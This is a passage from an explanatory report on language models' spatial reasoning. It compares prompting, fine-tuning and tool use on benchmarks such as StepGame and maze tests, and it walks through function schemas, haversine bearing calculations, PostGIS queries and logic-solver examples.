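The gains are large, but each figure comes from only 20 questions, so the rise from 65% to 95% is six more correct answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo gained much less. On questions with ten facts, its accuracy rose from 20% to 24% with written steps, and to 35% when GPT-4 had put the facts in order first. In a separate test, it translated 192 of 200 single sentences correctly, so its remaining errors probably came mostly from keeping track of the coordinates.

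An earlier study found that chain of thought did not consistently help on StepGame and could lower accuracy on long problems, because a model has more chances to make a mistake in a longer text. Li, Hogg and Cohn's prompt may have worked better because it specified exactly what to write at each step.

In tests of newer models, *Spatial Reasoning via Modality Switching Between Language and Symbolic Representations* (2026) found that converting a StepGame story into a grid gave the best overall results, especially on long stories. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B gained most when the grid left out irrelevant objects. GPT-5.1 already did well from text alone, which suggests this kind of help matters less as models improve. A logic program answers every question in the corrected StepGame benchmark.

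### Mazes as lists and as drawings

*Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind *SpatialBench*, gives a more recent example of a large gain from prompting. It tested four models on 50 mazes at each of five sizes, from 5×5 to 9×9 squares. Each maze came either as a list of connected squares or as a drawing with characters for walls and open squares. The plain prompt asked only for the route. Other versions asked the model to reason step by step first, or to explain the route afterwards. The table shows how many of the 5×5 mazes each model solved.

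| Model | List, plain prompt | List, reasoning first | List, explanation afterwards | Drawing, plain prompt | Drawing, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8% | 86% | 78% | 34% | 34% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 78% | 74% | 0% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 14% | 74% | 80% | 16% | 30% |
| GPT-5-mini | 32% | 30% | 16% | 32% | 32% |

Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, solved none of the listed mazes with the plain prompt and 78% when it reasoned first. With the plain prompt, the models' most common mistake was to head straight for the goal through the walls. Larger mazes were still harder with written reasoning, and Haiku solved only 24% of the 9×9 mazes that way.

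Asking for an explanation afterwards worked almost as well, which is puzzling because a model generates text in order, so an explanation that follows the route can't improve it. The models may have reasoned before answering anyway, or the prompt's questions about walls and dead ends may have helped, so the rise to 78% may not be due to written reasoning alone.

Solved examples had mixed effects. Adding three of them to the plain prompt raised Gemini's score on the 5×5 lists from 8% to 32% but left Haiku's at zero. When DeepSeek-Chat was already reasoning before it answered, three examples lowered its score on 6×6 lists from 68% to 44%.

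The gains also depended on the maze's format. Reasoning first helped Gemini 2.5 Flash on lists but not on drawings. Some of the gap between its 86% on lists and 34% on drawings may come from the drawings themselves. In the paper's sample drawing, walls and the edge of the grid enclose the end square, so no route reaches it. That may be only a careless illustration, but four quite different models all scored between 26% and 34% on drawings after reasoning, as one would expect if many of the test drawings had no solution. Scoring also required a route to match the stored answer exactly, although the mazes contain loops and can have more than one good route.

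*Navigating Mazes with Large Language Models* (van Noesel, 2026), a master's thesis from Delft University of Technology, avoids the problem of multiple routes by using mazes with exactly one route between any two squares. Van Noesel tested 11 ways of describing a maze and three ways of giving the answer on Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in 9,900 runs. The score was the share of the route a model completed before its first mistake.

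Both models did best when a JSON file listed each square's neighbours, and worst with pictures and character drawings. In the larger mazes, Gemini 2.5 Pro named the wrong starting square for 78% of the pictures and 55% of the character drawings, so it had often misread the maze before looking for a route. The pictures had grid lines only one pixel wide, which may have made them harder to read. The JSON list was the longest description, because it gives every connection twice, although Van Noesel had expected shorter descriptions to work better.

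The models did best when they listed the coordinates of the squares on the route and worst when they gave instructions such as "forward" and "left" from the traveller's point of view. Flash-Lite scored close to zero on those instructions, which require a model to keep track of which way the traveller is facing.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning also used words typical of a systematic search, such as "queue" and "visited", more often with the neighbour lists. With pictures and drawings, the model relied more on rules of thumb, such as heading down and to the right, and more often claimed success without support. These are correlations across formats, so they don't show that systematic search caused the better scores.

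Changing the input can therefore matter more than changing the instructions. *Do Maps Still Matter for Machines* (2026), which used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, reached a similar conclusion about maps that shade each region by value. But a developer who has only a picture of the building must first convert it correctly into a neighbour list.

### Definitions help some models and hurt others

Another approach is to define the terms in the prompt. In *Evaluating Intrinsic Geospatial Topological Reasoning in LLMs*, Xie, Hsu and colleagues (2025) asked eight models 160 questions about how US states and time zones relate. The models had to choose among the eight RCC-8 relations, which were given everyday names. Illinois is "covered by" the Central time zone because part of its border is also the zone's edge, while Missouri is "within" it.

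The researchers compared a plain question, the question with definitions of the eight relations (which they call prompt optimisation), and the question with both the definitions and instructions to reason step by step.

| Model | Plain | With definitions | With definitions and steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 67% | 79% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 86% | 82% |
| o3-mini | 66% | 76% | 82% |
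| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65% | 61% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 48% | 47% | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 | 46% | 47% | 51% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39% | 35% | 39% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 28% | 22% | 26% |

Adding definitions raised the scores of three reasoning models by 9 to 13 points. The other five models' results ranged from losing about six points to gaining less than one. Five points is only eight questions, so some of the small changes may be due to chance. Adding steps helped most models but lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by four points.

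Definitions raised o3-mini's overall score but lowered its accuracy on "covers" from 75% to 35%, or from 15 correct answers to seven. Xie and colleagues suggest that the formal meanings conflicted with everyday usage, in which "covers" and "contains" are often interchangeable. Some models also wrote in their explanations that a state's border touched the edge of the time zone, but still answered "within".

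A prompt that improves one model may therefore make another worse, and a developer who switches models has to test it again.

### Examples in the prompt compared with fine-tuning

In-context examples are solved questions placed in the prompt. Andreakis and colleagues compared them with fine-tuning on the 5,760 direction questions, using the one-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3.

| Method | Correct answers |
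|---|---|
| No examples | 4.38% |
| 16 examples in the prompt | 11.43% |
| 400 examples in the prompt | 20.00% |
| Fine-tuning on constructed questions | 100.00% |

Without examples, the model tended to copy a direction from the question, most often the first one. With 16 examples, two for each possible answer, it mainly learned to reply in the right format and still did worse than random guessing (12.5%). With 400 examples, which took up about 14,000 tokens, it tended to settle on one answer. In one experiment, it answered "south" to 3,380 of 4,800 questions and scored 12.8%, about what it would have scored by always answering "south".

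Examples could also lower the model's accuracy. When all 16 came from one lake template, accuracy on the other templates fell from 7.35% to 3.75%.

Fine-tuning worked far better. For the final version, the researchers generated new questions about moving along the edge of something. In one, Jeff saunters south along the east border of San Marino, and the model must say which way San Marino is (west). In another, a dog crawls south along the same border, and the model must say where Italy is (east).

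Andreakis and colleagues conclude that the training data should include every direction, conflicting cases like these, and separate examples of each element, such as turning round, but needs little variety in verbs and subjects. The same method also raised the scores of a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model and two small Qwen 3.5 models from between 13% and 22% to 100%.

The 100% score is less impressive than it looks because the benchmark guided the choice of training data. After each round, the researchers checked which templates the model still failed and added paraphrases of them. One version got every park question wrong, and the next, trained on paraphrased park questions, got them all right. The result shows that a tiny model can learn to recognise six known patterns in different words, but not how it would do on a pattern it wasn't trained on.

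### What the small model learned

The correct answer is the opposite of the side named in the question for every template except the two about islands, where it is the same side. Experiments that trained the model on only some of the templates suggest that it learned parts of this rule as separate patterns. After training on one lake template, it was almost perfect on the park, road and other lake templates but got every island question wrong. After training on one lake, one park and one island template, it learned the exception, but its accuracy on road questions dropped to 14%.

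Directions missing from the training data caused much more trouble than missing verbs had. When the training questions never mentioned north-east or south-west, the model got only 33% of questions with those directions right. It failed all of the island questions and exactly half of the rest. This suggests the model hadn't learned to combine directions, since someone who understood north and east wouldn't need separate practice with north-east.

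The training also did not carry over to other spatial questions. Models fine-tuned on the benchmark's templates scored between 12.7% and 14.9% on StepGame, where the untrained model scored 14.2% and random guessing would give 11.1%. Transfer was no better in the other direction. A model fine-tuned on short StepGame questions scored 14.4% on the lake, park, road and island questions. Fine-tuning on a table of compass compositions raised the StepGame score only slightly, to 18.4%, although StepGame also requires combining facts.

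Li, Zhu and colleagues found a similar limit with mazes when they fine-tuned T5, an older Google model. After training on 8,000 mazes of 5×5 squares, it solved 81% of new 5×5 mazes but only 9% of 9×9 mazes. When trained on 9×9 mazes, it solved 54% of 9×9 mazes and 78% of 5×5 mazes. The model could therefore handle mazes smaller than those it was trained on, but not larger ones.

Fine-tuning on the direction templates also made Gemma worse at easy school science questions. The base model answered 69% of them correctly, while the fine-tuned versions answered between 50% and 61%. Andreakis and colleagues consider this drop acceptable for a device with one job. A fine-tuned model can also depend on the text around the question. One version, trained without the usual chat instructions, got every question right on the simplest lake and island templates when the instructions were absent, but scored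 0% on the benchmark when they were present.

### Larger models

Gemma has only one billion parameters and had to answer in one word, without writing out steps, so its result doesn't show what training can do for the largest models. Larger models also start with much more ability. Without this special training, o1 was almost perfect on the lake, park and island questions, and GPT-5.4 was almost perfect on the moving board. OpenAI may have included spatial tasks in these models' training, but if so, what they learned carries over to new questions much better than the patterns Gemma learned.

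Some direct evidence suggests that larger models generalise better from fine-tuning. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) trained LLaVA-NeXT-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model that reads images, on questions whose correct answers were all horizontal relations, such as left and right. Its accuracy on vertical relations in a different benchmark rose from 65% to 79%, compared with 86% after training on both horizontal and vertical relations. Gemma, a smaller model, failed two-thirds of the questions with directions it hadn't been trained on. The comparison is loose because LLaVA-NeXT read pictures and Gemma read only text. LLaVA-NeXT's gain also disappeared on the test that matched its training data. Vertical words had appeared in that data only as wrong options, so the model may have learned to reject them.

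*Reconstruction as Spatial Evaluation* (2026) fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on up to 50,000 spatial examples with written reasoning. The model's average score on ten outside spatial benchmarks rose from 61.0 to 65.1, with most of the gain coming from the first 10,000 examples. Its scores on all eight general benchmarks also improved, so fine-tuning doesn't always reduce general ability, though it did with Gemma. But most of the spatial errors remained after the four-point gain.

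Training seems to transfer better between similar tasks. *Towards a Data-Centric Understanding of Spatial Reasoning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes work in which training on one type of spatial task helped mainly with other tasks of that type, and had little effect on other types or even made performance worse. *SpaceCast-Bench* (2026) found that models with existing spatial training were no better at working out where things would be after a change. Training on the benchmark's own generated data did help, including on six other benchmarks. Some tasks barely respond to training. In *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (2026), reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, raised a three-billion-parameter model's score on spatial puzzles from 2.6% to 3.6%.

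Google has tried training a larger model to follow routes on maps. *Teaching AI to read a map* (Panagopoulou and Goyal, 2026) describes how AI models drew maps of imaginary zoos, malls and parks, and a program picked out possible walkways by colour. Another AI model checked them, and a standard shortest-path algorithm found the routes. The researchers then fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash and the open-weight Gemma 3 27B on 23,000 of these routes and tested them on real maps.

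Google's measure matches points on the model's route with points on a route a person drew and adds up the distances between them, so a lower score is better. Gemini's error fell from 1.29 to 0.87, and Gemma's from 1.29 to 1.13. The share of attempts that produced a usable list of coordinates rose from 88.3% to 94.7% for Gemma, but hardly changed for Gemini, which was already at 98.1%. Google calls this share the success rate, but a route that cuts through a wall can still count as a success.

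In *MapTrace* (Panagopoulou, Purohit and colleagues, 2025), Gemma's error rose after fine-tuning on three of nine types of map, with the largest increase on urban maps, from 0.97 to 1.53. The paper suggests this is partly because the trained model attempts harder routes that it used to fail completely. That could explain some of the increase, but Gemma's success rate rose by only about six percentage points overall. A simple program that reads walkways from the map's colours, with no training, had a lower average error (0.79) than the fine-tuned Gemini, although it produced a route only 73% of the time.

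Fine-tuning is a reasonable alternative to tools when a device has to answer a few known types of question without a connection or a larger model. Andreakis and colleagues did all their training on one consumer graphics card, and the version that reached 99.91% took about 47 hours. But the developer has to foresee every type of question and every direction, and any facts about places the model learns will go out of date. A function that computes a compass bearing from two sets of coordinates handles north-east without any training.

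## How does a tool call answer a spatial question?

With a tool, a model can answer "Which way is Reno from Los Angeles?" without doing any geometry. It only has to request the right function with the two cities' coordinates and put the result into words.

### The loop

The developer first describes the function to the model. The description has a name, a sentence or two about when to use the function, and a schema, which is a formal list of the inputs and their types. Here is one for comparing two places, in the format from OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers:

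```json
{
  "type": "function",
  "name": "compare_places",
  "description": "Distance and direction from one point to another.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "from_lat": {"type": "number", "description": "Degrees, north positive"},
      "from_lon": {"type": "number", "description": "Degrees, east positive"},
      "to_lat": {"type": "number", "description": "Degrees, north positive"},
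      "to_lon": {"type": "number", "description": "Degrees, east positive"}
    },
    "required": ["from_lat", "from_lon", "to_lat", "to_lon"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  },
  "strict": true
}
```

The developer's program sends this description to the model along with the user's question. The model never receives the code inside the function, so it relies on these few lines alone. OpenAI suggests that developers ask whether an intern could use the function correctly with the same information.

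The description becomes part of the prompt, in a syntax that OpenAI trained its models on. The model then generates tokens as usual, but they spell out a call instead of a sentence:

```json
{
  "name": "compare_places",
  "arguments": {
    "from_lat": 34.0522, "from_lon": -118.2437,
    "to_lat": 39.5296, "to_lon": -119.8138
  }
}
```

The call is only text. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model "never runs anything on its own". The developer's program reads the call, checks the inputs and runs the function. It then sends the model a second request containing the question, the call and the result. The model replies with an answer or another call, and the program repeats the cycle until a reply contains no call.

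Some questions need several rounds of tool calls. HERE Technologies' *How to help LLMs understand the physical world* (2026), by a company that sells map data, gives the example of finding a coffee stop near a charging station halfway from Bordeaux to Montpellier. The system has to locate both cities, compute the route, find its midpoint, search near that point and check the travel times. The model can't write the search request until it has the midpoint's location, and each extra round adds a delay.

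By default, the model decides whether to call a function. A developer can change this setting to require the model to call at least one function, or one particular function, which makes sense in an app that only answers questions about distance.

The last line of the description turns on strict mode. In this mode, the program that picks the model's tokens allows only those that fit the schema, so the model can't write "34.05 N" where the function requires a number. This ensures that the call contains four numbers, but they may be wrong.

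Ordinary code can also check that a latitude lies between −90 and 90. This would catch a call that swapped the latitude and longitude of Los Angeles, because −118 is not a possible latitude. It would not catch a missing minus sign on the longitude, which would put the point in eastern China. The function would then return a distance to Reno of about 9,900 km, which is correct for the coordinates it received.

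When a check fails, the program can return an error message instead of a result. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, Claude retries two or three times with corrections before it apologises to the user.

### Is Reno east or west of Los Angeles?

In *Distortions in judged spatial relations* (1978), Stevens and Coupe asked people to draw the direction from one American city to another on a circle with north at the top. Most of them put Reno east of San Diego, although it is to the west. Stevens and Coupe's explanation is that people remember the relative positions of the states and which state each city is in, then infer the direction between cities from that. Nevada is mostly east of California, so people infer that every city in Nevada is east of every city in California. But California slants south-east, which puts both San Diego and Los Angeles further east than Reno.

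Tversky's *Distortions in Cognitive Maps* (1992) describes the same mistake with the two Portlands. Portland, Maine, is well south of Portland, Oregon, but most people thought it was farther north because Maine borders Canada and Oregon doesn't.

A function that works from coordinates doesn't need to know about states. To settle east or west, it subtracts one longitude from the other:

−119.8138 − (−118.2437) = −1.5701

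The result is negative, so Reno is 1.57 degrees further west. The code also has to allow for the line in the Pacific where longitude jumps from 180 to −180. Subtracting Fiji's longitude, about 178, from Samoa's, about −172, gives −350. Adding 360 gives the right answer, 10 degrees east.

The function can calculate the distance with the haversine formula, which gives the shortest distance over the surface of a sphere. In the formula, φ₁ and φ₂ are the two latitudes, Δφ is the difference between them, Δλ is the difference in longitude, and R is the Earth's mean radius, 6,371 km. The code must first convert the angles from degrees to radians.

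a = sin²(Δφ/2) + cos φ₁ · cos φ₂ · sin²(Δλ/2)

d = 2R · arcsin(√a)

The quantity √a is half the length of a straight tunnel between the two cities, measured in Earth radii. The second line converts it into d, the distance along the surface. For Los Angeles and Reno, a is 0.002403, √a is 0.04902, and d is about 625 km.

The initial bearing is the compass direction in which the shortest route sets off:

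θ = atan2(sin Δλ · cos φ₂, cos φ₁ · sin φ₂ − sin φ₁ · cos φ₂ · cos Δλ)

The function atan2 takes two numbers, which here measure how far the destination lies to the east and to the north, and returns the angle between north and the destination. The eastward number is −0.0211 and the northward one is 0.0956, so Reno lies 12.5 degrees to the west of due north. Compass bearings run clockwise from 0 to 360, which makes this 347.5 degrees. The function might return:

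```json
{"lon_difference": -1.57, "distance_km": 624.9,
 "bearing_deg": 347.5, "compass": "north"}
```

The model can then write that Reno is slightly further west than Los Angeles, about 625 km away and almost due north.

Which bearings count as north depends on the system of directions. On an eight-point compass, north covers everything from 337.5 to 22.5 degrees, so a bearing of 340 degrees is north. On a 16-point compass, the same bearing is north-north-west. In the Cardinal Direction Calculus, where north means exactly due north, it is north-west. If a function returned only the eight-point label "north", the model could not tell whether a place was east or west of due north, so the developer's choice of outputs affects which questions the model can answer.

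The calculation is repeatable but not perfectly accurate, because it treats the Earth as a sphere when it is slightly flattened. This typically causes errors of up to 0.3%. A function that allows for the flattening gives about 624 km for this pair. Either figure is fine for planning a trip, but a surveyor would need the more accurate function.

The bearing can also mislead a model that uses it to answer the wrong question. The shortest route from Portland, Oregon, to Portland, Maine, starts at a bearing of about 74 degrees, somewhat north of east, and later curves south. A model that concluded from this that Maine's Portland is further north would make the same mistake as the people Tversky describes. Comparing the two latitudes shows that it is further south.

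### Names in place of coordinates

In the Reno example, the model supplied the coordinates from memory. An error of a kilometre in either city's position would change the distance by at most a kilometre and the bearing by about a tenth of a degree. But coordinates with that error would be too inaccurate for ranking bakeries around a park.

Developers can avoid this by letting the model pass a name, such as "Reno, Nevada", and having a geocoder look up the coordinates. *Language Interfaces for Maps*, from the mapping software company Development Seed, describes a user who asks about tree cover loss in the Brazilian state of Pará. The model passes "Pará, Brazil" to a geocoding service, and the boundary comes from a known source that the user can check.

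Place names can be ambiguous. Texas has two towns called Reno, so a geocoder given only "Reno" has to choose. The mapping company Mapbox offers models a search function that can ask the user which match they meant. In apps that don't support such questions, the function returns its best match.

People also describe areas that have no name. Element 84 (2025), a company that builds geospatial software, has an open-source library that handles phrases such as "within 2 km off the coast of Maui, west of Kahului". The model turns the phrase into a sequence of operations. It might find Maui's coastline, take the strip of sea within 2 km of it, and keep the part west of Kahului. Standard geometry software then carries out these operations on open map data and returns an exact outline.

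### Which design suits which question

Developers divide the work between the model and the software in several ways, and many products combine them.

| Design | What the model writes | What it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed functions | The function's name and inputs | Calculations that users often need |
| Spatial database | A query | Searches through many records with several conditions |
| Code | A short program | Unusual calculations |
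| Symbolic solver | Facts and rules | Arrangements described in words |
| Map service | A search or a route request | Current places, opening hours and travel times |
| Names in place of coordinates | A place name or description | Real places, together with most of the other designs |
| Check on a proposed layout | The layout | Design tasks with many acceptable answers |

Fixed functions are the easiest to test, because a developer can run each one on cases with known answers. Mapbox provides 17 functions that do geometry without contacting a map service, including distance, bearing, area, the nearest of several points, and whether a point lies inside a boundary. Mapbox offers them through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI models to outside software, so they work with many models.

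A long list of functions takes up space in the prompt and makes it harder for the model to choose the right one. OpenAI suggests offering fewer than 20 at the start, and its newer models can search for rarely used ones. *GeoNatureAgent (GNA)* (2026), a test of environmental analysis, offers 16. *GISAgentBench* (2026), a test based on the work of mapping professionals, offers 128, and the agents it tested failed mostly by leaving out steps or doing them in the wrong order. Even a long list limits the system to the calculations its developer foresaw.

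A spatial database combines calculations with a search. PostGIS, an extension to the PostgreSQL database, can find the places within a given distance, the nearest place, and the places inside a boundary. *LimoBench* (2026), which tests language models on location questions, uses it to compute the correct answers. For the nearest open bakery with a step-free entrance to a point in Los Angeles, the model could write:

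```sql
SELECT name
FROM bakeries
WHERE is_open AND step_free
ORDER BY ST_Distance(location, 'POINT(-118.2437 34.0522)'::geography)
LIMIT 1;
```

The database checks both conditions for every bakery on record, so it can't overlook one as a model can when it reads through a list. But this query measures straight-line distance. In the earlier example of four bakeries around a park, it would pick the one on Station Road, even though that bakery is on the far side of the railway. Finding the shortest walk requires a routing program.

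Writing such queries requires knowing PostGIS's geometry types and coordinate systems, among other things (*From Questions to Queries*, 2025). PostGIS expects longitude before latitude, the reverse of the usual spoken order. The word "geography" in the query makes the database treat the coordinates as points on a globe and return distances in metres. If the database stored Los Angeles and Reno as flat geometry in degrees, it would apply Pythagoras' theorem to the degrees and return a distance of about 5.7. The query would run without an error, and the model might report 5.7 km.

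When no function or query fits, the model can write a program. OpenAI lets developers define a tool that accepts Python code, and Anthropic offers one that runs code on its own servers. Running code would suit several of the furnished-room questions that models got wrong when they worked in text. A few lines can calculate the area of an L-shaped sofa with the shoelace formula, without arithmetic errors, and a longer program can test every candidate for the largest empty rectangle.

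The program gives the same result each time it runs, but the model may write a different program if someone asks the same question again. Some programs don't run at all. *GeoNatureAgent (GNA)* cites a finding that 58% of model-written code for Google Earth Engine, a service for analysing satellite images, failed to execute. When a program crashes, it produces an error message that the model can act on, but a program with the wrong formula produces a number that looks normal.

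### Symbolic solvers

Some questions have no coordinates, such as the one about the bakery that is left of the bank, which is left of the school. For these, the model can translate the text into facts and rules for a symbolic solver. In answer set programming (ASP), a logic programming language, the question about the building in the middle becomes:

```
left(bakery, bank).
left(bank, school).
left(X, Z) :- left(X, Y), left(Y, Z).
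middle(Y) :- left(X, Y), left(Y, Z).
```

The first two lines are the facts from the question. The symbol ":-" means "if", so the third line makes X left of Z if X is left of Y and Y is left of Z. The last line defines a middle building as one with something on each side. The solver works through every combination of buildings and concludes that the bank is in the middle.

Solvers are most useful when the facts leave several possibilities open. Suppose the bakery and the school are both left of the bank, and the developer adds a rule that, of any two buildings, one must be left of the other. The solver returns two arrangements, one with the bakery first and one with the school first. A model working in text may give only one of them, just as ChatGPT-4 left out most of the possible relations between regions in 2023.

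If a developer writes the general rules once, the model only has to supply the facts. The solver's answer is correct if the rules are right and the model has translated the sentences correctly. If the model turns "the bakery is left of the bank" into left(bank, bakery), the solver will apply the rules correctly to the wrong layout.

### Map services offered to models

These designs can answer questions about a bakery that opened last month only if someone keeps the data up to date. Map companies already do this, and several now sell access to their data for use by AI models.

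Google's *Maps Experience agent tools* is a set of six functions that work with any model. One searches for places, one finds places along a route, one computes routes, and one looks up the weather. The other two turn names and map links into place IDs, which are fixed codes for particular places that the model can pass on instead of copying coordinates.

For the bakery question, a model could search for bakeries near the park and then request a walking route to each. Four bakeries would take five requests. Google charges $7 per 1,000 requests after the first 10,000 each month, so the answer would cost about 3.5 cents. A basic search returns at most five places, and a more expensive version returns up to ten. In a dense neighbourhood, the results could omit the bakery with the shortest walk.

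Google also builds a version into its Gemini models, called Grounding with Google Maps, which gives them data on more than 250 million places. Google describes it as a textual search tool that works much like typing into Google Maps. It suits requests such as finding Italian restaurants within a 15-minute walk, and its answers link to their sources. It currently supports only English. The separate functions are better for a developer who wants to control each step, such as comparing walking distances in code.

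Map services are less predictable than a distance function. Place data changes, and Google's more expensive route requests account for live traffic, so the same request can return a different travel time an hour later. Google's place search also returns an AI-generated summary, so part of the tool's output comes from a language model. HERE Technologies, which sells a competing service, notes that its approach depends on outside systems that may be slow or unavailable.

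### Checking a layout that the model proposes

An office floor plan has many acceptable furniture layouts, so there is no single answer for a function to calculate. But code can check whether a proposed layout is physically possible.

OpenAI's *Evaluating Grounded Spatial Reasoning with GPT-5.5* (2026) describes a system of this kind. GPT-5.5 received an image of an empty office floor plan, a list of planning rules and a catalogue of furniture sizes. The rules required two open offices, a reception area and an executive suite, with at least 48 inches of clearance along the main walkways. The model wrote a file listing the position, size and rotation of every item and the purpose of every room.

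OpenAI allowed only rotations of 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, which makes overlaps easy to find. Two rectangles at these angles overlap when their centres are closer than half their combined width in one direction and closer than half their combined depth in the other. In the catalogue, an executive desk is 84 by 36 inches and a guest chair is 28 by 28. If the model puts the chair directly in front of the desk with their centres 30 inches apart, they overlap, because half their combined depth is (36 + 28)/2 = 32 inches. The code can fix this by moving the chair back two inches.

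The system rejected any layout with overlapping furniture, furniture in a wall, or furniture outside its assigned zone. It also scored layouts on whether the choice of rooms made sense, which GPT-5.5 partly judged, and on how closely they resembled layouts made by a person, but did not reject any for a low score.

OpenAI needed several attempts to divide the work well. An early layout passed every check but scored only 0.064 for resemblance to the reference, because OpenAI was comparing images of the furniture, and a good layout that places furniture differently hardly overlaps with the reference. In another run, the furniture looked plausible but the model had put the reception in the wrong area. OpenAI then had the model assign a purpose to each room before placing the furniture. Later, the code filled the office with 38 workstations because its rules for required furniture applied to too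 many rooms.

In the strongest run, the model corrected an item that was outside its zone. The code then removed the remaining collisions between desks and storage cabinets by trying other rotations and shifting items. The resulting layout was physically valid, though the purposes the model gave some rooms still differed from those in the human reference.

OpenAI published a few selected runs and no success rate, so the example can't show how often the method works. The example does show which errors code can catch. A program can check whether a desk is inside a wall, but not whether an unlabelled room was meant to be the reception.

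### What the tool guarantees

A deterministic tool always returns the same result for the same inputs and data. For the coordinates in the Reno example, the function returns 625 km and 347.5 degrees however the user words the question and however many other people are using the service. With strict mode on, the developer can also rely on the inputs having the required format.

The model can still call the wrong function or pass the wrong inputs. If it swaps the two cities, the function works out the direction from Reno to Los Angeles, so the distance is still 625 km but the compass label is "south". Rewording the question can change the call the model makes, although it can't change the function's arithmetic.

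The model may also misreport the result, for example by writing "625 miles" after receiving 625 km. Google warns that a model's response might not match what its map functions returned and tells developers to check it.

Developers can reduce this last risk by showing the tool's result directly. Development Seed suggests building systems in which the model never generates the output itself, "guaranteeing that there are no hallucinations". That claim is too strong, because the model could still pick the wrong region, and the system would then show accurate data about the wrong place.

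Development Seed's other suggestion, which deals with that problem better, is for the interface to show the user which tools the model called and let them correct a step, such as the location. Mapbox's functions can also draw their results on a map inside the chat. If the model had dropped the minus sign from the longitude of Los Angeles, the user would see a pin in China.

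## How much more accurate are models with tools?

Giving a model a tool can raise its accuracy by more than 90 percentage points, but it can also lower it. Most of the largest gains are on questions that need exact data the model doesn't have, such as the coordinates of a small business. The gains are much smaller when a current reasoning model can work out the answer in writing. The fairest comparison is to test the same model on the same questions with and without the tool, but the developers of several well-known systems never did this.

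### StepGame and the solver

Some of the clearest early gains came on StepGame, the benchmark of linked facts such as "A is to the left of B". In *Coupling Large Language Models with Logic Programming for Robust and General Reasoning*, Yang, Ishay and Lee (2023) used a version with distracting facts added. OpenAI's GPT-3 translated the sentences into facts, and an ASP solver combined them.

Suppose a story has three sentences. A is to the left of B. B is up and to the right of C, at 45 degrees. C is at the 12 o'clock position from D. The question is where A is relative to D. The language model turns the sentences into three facts:

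```
is(a, left, b).
is(b, top_right, c).
is(c, top, d).
```

A simplified version of the solver's program needs a starting point and one rule:

```
at(d, 0, 0).
at(P, X+DX, Y+DY) :- is(P, R, Q), at(Q, X, Y), offset(R, DX, DY).
```

Under the rule, if P stands in relation R to Q, P's position is Q's position plus the offset for R. The developer lists the offsets once: (−1, 0) for left, (1, 1) for top right, (0, 1) for top, and so on. Starting from D at (0, 0), the solver puts C at (0, 1), B at (1, 2) and A at (0, 2). A final rule determines the direction only from whether each coordinate is negative, zero or positive. A's x-coordinate is zero and its y-coordinate is positive, so A is directly above D.

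The language model only has to recognise that "north east of", "above at 2 o'clock" and "to the top right of" mean the same thing, and does no addition. GPT-3 was good at this, although Yang and colleagues had to list in the prompt which direction each clock position stands for.

| Method | 1 fact | 3 facts | 5 facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 with solved examples | 55% | 25% | 32% |
| GPT-3 with chain of thought | 61% | 30% | 35% |
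| GPT-3 with the solver | 93% | 89% | 93% |

With ten facts, the version with the solver still scored 88.3%. Yang and colleagues used a newer version of GPT-3 and only 100 questions per length for the two rows without a solver, so the comparison isn't exact. The newer version should have raised those scores, so the solver's real advantage was probably at least as large as the measured one. The system still needed a good translator, and with a smaller GPT-3 model it got only 45% of the one-fact questions right.

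Most of the remaining errors were in the answer key. Yang and colleagues checked 1,000 of the system's answers by hand and found 108 that disagreed with the key. The key was wrong in 107 of those cases. Li and colleagues then tested the method on their corrected version of the benchmark, where it made two errors in 1,000 questions, both caused by GPT-3's translations. They also replaced GPT-3 with a program that matches each sentence to StepGame's list of templates, and this combination made no errors.

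The perfect score therefore involved no language model. Even in the version with GPT-3, the solver did all the spatial reasoning. The language model can handle new wording, whereas template matching fails on any sentence that matches no template. StepGame's sentences are unusually regular, and gains are smaller on less regular text.

Yang and colleagues made a cleaner comparison on bAbI, an older collection of 20 types of simple question, by testing the same GPT-3 version with examples alone, with chain of thought and with the solver. On questions about finding a path between rooms, it scored 21%, 29% and 100% respectively. On questions about relative positions, it scored 66%, 71% and 100%.

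### Do reasoning models still need a solver?

GPT-3 was so weak at combining facts that almost any reliable method would have beaten it. *Empirical Analysis of Chain-of-Thought and Solver-Augmented Large Language Models* (Wang, Seggoju and Paschke, 2026) tests whether solvers still help GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek's R1. The questions are about logic instead of space, but the work is divided in the same way. The model either reasons in writing or translates the problem into formal logic for a solver.

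On three standard benchmarks, the solver changed each model's average score by less than one point, and it slightly lowered the averages of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. All four models scored at least 96% on every benchmark without it. A similar system from 2023 added about 12 points to GPT-4's score on two of the same benchmarks. Part of the difference comes from the method. Earlier systems often let the model correct its translation or took a vote among several attempts, while Wang and colleagues allowed one attempt and guessed at random when the translation was invalid.

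The solver was more useful on longer problems. Wang and colleagues generated new problems that need up to 17 steps of deduction. The solver and written reasoning did about equally well up to five steps, but the solver led by 5 points at six to nine steps, 8 points at 10 to 13 and 14 points at 14 to 17. Its accuracy also fell on longer problems, because the translations contained more errors. The true lead may be larger, because Wang and colleagues discarded problems on which a language model's answer disagreed with the solver's, which probably removed some that written reasoning gets wrong.

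These step counts don't carry over directly to spatial questions. At each deduction step, the model must choose the relevant rule from a long list, while at each step along a route it only has to update a position and a heading. GPT-5.4 tracked routes of up to 200 actions almost perfectly without a tool, so a solver has little room to improve accuracy on that task.

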